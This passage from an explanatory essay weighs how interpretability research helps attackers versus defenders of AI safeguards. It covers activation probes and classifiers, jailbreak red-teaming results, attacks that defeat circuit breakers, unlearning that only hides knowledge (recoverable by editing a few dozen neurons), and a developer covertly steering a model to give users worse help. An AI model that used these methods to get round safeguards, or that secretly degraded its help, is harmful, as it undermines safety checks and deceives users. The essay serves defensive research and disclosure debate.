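The probe with windows did almost as well as Flash overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to Flash. The combination sent 8 per cent of requests to Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone, though the uncertainties are wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

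This is still far from a solution. In the test reported in the fifth column, another Gemini model had rewritten each attack as part of a story, and the windowed probe missed more than two fifths of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probe also flagged 6.7 per cent of short, harmless questions about computer security, and Flash flagged 14.1 per cent, which would annoy many people who defend computer systems for a living.

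Anthropic has built a similar system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a linear probe screens every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. This version cost a fortieth as much to run as an earlier design in which a language model checked everything. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of real conversations, compared with 0.38 per cent for Anthropic's first published system.

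People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, but no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a good result, but it calls for caution because paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak in a version without probes. Expert testers outside that programme later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

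Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a text classifier were more accurate together than either was alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. One possible reason is that an attacker may find wording that a separate classifier doesn't understand, but the model has to understand the request to answer it, so the meaning should appear somewhere in its activations. In support of this, Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes caught requests written in cipher better than language models did.

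An attacker who reads these papers learns how the probes work but can't run them without access to the activations of Gemini or Claude. The same requirement limits defenders who don't control the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's closed model would have to rely on that developer's probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that enforces one fixed policy on one model, and whether it would transfer to other deployed systems is still an open question.

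### Circuit breakers

Detection leaves the model itself unchanged. In 2024 some hoped for a more direct defence, and Time reported Anthropic's suggestion that suppressing certain features might prevent jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues tried a related approach that year in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Zou, who had introduced representation engineering with Hendrycks, describes the general idea in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* as fine-tuning a model towards a target in its representations instead of in its text.

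A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. If h is the original model's activation and h′ is the activation of the model in training, the method minimises two quantities:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

on ordinary text: ‖h − h′‖²

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first line therefore pushes the activations on harmful text away from anything the original model could use to continue, and the second keeps everything else as it was. A model trained this way tends to break off or write nonsense when it starts a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Averaged over a range of attacks, the method reduced the success rate by 87 per cent in Mistral 7B and 90 per cent in Llama 3 8B, with little change in general ability.

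Later tests were much less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that an attack using access to the model's internals succeeded every time, which matters mainly for models with open weights. In the same year, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI had people attack defences of this kind through ordinary multi-turn conversations. The team reported success rates above 70 per cent, compared with single digits for automated single-message attacks. The testers needed only text, so this result applies to closed models too.

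Circuit breakers still make attacks harder, and a developer could combine them with probes. But the original tests measured resistance to a list of existing attacks, and people soon found others that worked. Identifying the states that accompany harmful answers and training the model away from them did not prevent every way of getting such answers, which resembles what Hase and colleagues found for facts.

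### Hidden knowledge in models trained to forget

Defending an open-weight model is harder still, because the safeguard has to keep working however people modify the model after downloading it. One approach, called unlearning, aims to remove the dangerous knowledge so that the model can't provide it even if its refusals are disabled. Developers usually test this with multiple-choice questions about the forbidden subject. With four options, a model that has lost all knowledge of the subject should score about 25 per cent, the same as random guessing.

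Shone and Dunlap's study of models trained to forget cybersecurity information shows how misleading this multiple-choice test can be. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives some of the figures. The test had 1,987 questions, and some of the 23 models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. For 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

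Inspecting the models' internals revealed two main ways the knowledge was hidden. Shone and Dunlap compare one to a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity acting as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way. With the other methods, the model appears to compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. In several models, changing a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

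This study is useful to both attackers and defenders. Developers need to know before releasing weights that most of these methods don't do what their scores suggest, but the same result reveals to anyone who wants to recover the knowledge that it is still in the model. The finding is less alarming for closed models, because answers stay suppressed as long as users can't access the weights.

Prompts can sometimes recover forgotten facts too. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a study published on 30 November, describes models that passed standard tests of forgetting but gave up the information when researchers changed the questions and prompted more strategically. The researchers recovered it in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is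 a maximum, so it doesn't show how badly unlearning usually fails.

### Weights that resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build resistance directly into the weights. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues then found that modest changes to the test could defeat TAR and similar protections. Shone and Dunlap also studied TAR, which was among the methods that suppressed answers near the output. If a safeguard leaves the knowledge in place, it has to block every way of recovering it, and an attacker can keep trying.

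Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than earlier defences had withstood. The method required no knowledge of the models' internals. It also has drawbacks. The filter may remove useful biology along with the dangerous material, and nobody can restore the knowledge for a laboratory that has a good reason to use it.

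Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tried to avoid that choice with a method called GRAM. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* explains the motive, which is that refusal training leaves dual-use knowledge in the model, so jailbreaks keep working. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the method confines this knowledge during training to particular modules, which developers can switch on or off. In principle a developer could give the full model to trusted users and delete a module before releasing the weights to everyone else.

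Anthropic has not tested GRAM on a leading model or applied it to Claude, and it measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Like Steerling, GRAM builds a usable structure into a model, so no one has to find one afterwards. If GRAM works at scale, it would be the first internal method to help defenders of open weights more than attackers.

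### Companies that change a model without telling users

The developer of a closed model can also use its access against the people who rely on the model. Steering suits this purpose because it adds no text to the prompt, whereas users can sometimes persuade a model to repeat a hidden instruction in its system prompt. Shiller's review also found little good evidence that models can report being steered. In theory, a company could steer a model to favour its own products or a political view, and users would see only slightly different answers.

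The best evidence that this is more than theory comes from Anthropic. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, including designing the chips used to train them. Willison (2026) reproduces the original wording, which listed steering vectors among the methods, along with prompt changes and a light form of fine-tuning, and said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

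Researchers and developers reacted angrily. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who called the policy "secret sabotage" and reports that they included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised and made the safeguards visible. By 11 June the revised system card described a classifier that hands such requests to an older Opus model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this use and that its serious mistake was concealing the restriction. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction as well.

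The episode shows that a leading developer considered hidden steering ready for a commercial product, but not how much the vectors contributed compared with the other methods. It also concerned the quality of technical help, not opinions. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, although in a 319-page document. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. A company that announced nothing would be much harder to catch. Outsiders could ask a model the same questions over several months and look for changes, but they couldn't easily tell steering from ordinary retraining.

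A company can slant a model with fine-tuning alone, so it doesn't need interpretability for such abuse. Interpretability may help auditors expose the abuse, as Shone and Dunlap's auditing work suggests, but only if the company lets them examine the weights. So whether attackers or defenders gain more again depends on access more than on technique.

### Should researchers publish?

Researchers have argued for years about how much of this work to publish. The early dispute was mostly about capabilities rather than safeguards. In 2023 some safety researchers were alarmed that the designers of H3, a language-model architecture, had drawn on interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* identifies this alarm as one reason for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no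 general rule would work, and that the decision should depend on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

One commenter replied that interpretability deserves no special caution, because anyone who strongly suspects that a result will make AI more capable should perhaps hold it back, whatever kind of research produced it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* adds that, as far as its author knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had reached the leading models. It also argues for care, because so few advances last that one that does could matter a great deal. Some supporters of interpretability would go further and share the most consequential findings only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to build more capable systems.

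*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, includes misuse and faster progress in capabilities among the field's risks. Publishing a weakness shows developers and governments that they shouldn't rely on a safeguard, but it also gives others the means to defeat it. Computer security researchers customarily tell the vendor first and publish after the flaw is fixed. This works for closed models but not for open weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair those copies.

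The benefit of disclosure is therefore mostly for future models. It is largest when disclosure changes a decision, such as when a company learns that refusal training won't protect a model whose weights it plans to release. Once that is widely known, developers learn less from another paper showing the same thing on a newer model, while a more convenient tool still helps attackers. Researchers can publish the finding, including success rates and the damage to the model's other abilities, but withhold the code. Others then can't easily check the result, though trusted reviewers could.

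Policy advocates have mostly stressed the defensive side. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund interpretability research and buy interpretable systems. The Federation expects interpretability to help with updating facts, unlearning and blocking jailbreaks. The evidence since then is mixed. Probes have greatly reduced the compute needed to block jailbreaks, but unlearning has mostly turned out to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

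### What to measure

To measure how much interpretability helps attackers, researchers would have to compare it with what attackers can already do. In a controlled experiment, one group could use only ordinary fine-tuning while another, with the same time and computing power, could also use interpretability tools. Researchers should then test how well the altered models perform harmful tasks. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a damaged model may agree to every request but give wrong answers.

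The matching test for defenders measures how long skilled people take to break a system with and without its probes, at the same false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues come close to this, but they changed other parts of the system between rounds of testing, and when they isolated the probes they used recorded attacks, which can't adapt.

Tests of unlearning need a model that never learned the material. Researchers could then compute

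resistance = training needed to restore the knowledge / training needed to teach it from scratch

Resistance near 1 would mean the knowledge is gone, and resistance near 0 would mean it is only hidden. If restoring the knowledge took 50 training steps and teaching it took 5,000, resistance would be 0.01. Deeb and Roger ran a related test in 2024. They took models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be deduced from the retraining. Accuracy on the untrained facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

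None of these tests measures how much harm people do. To measure it, investigators of cyberattacks and other incidents would need to record whether the attacker used an altered open-weight model or got past a closed model's safeguards. Download counts don't show how people use the models, and companies see only the misuse of their own systems. The balance between attackers and defenders could also change without any new discovery about internals, because each more capable open-weight release gives attackers a better model to alter and run where companies' probes can't monitor it.
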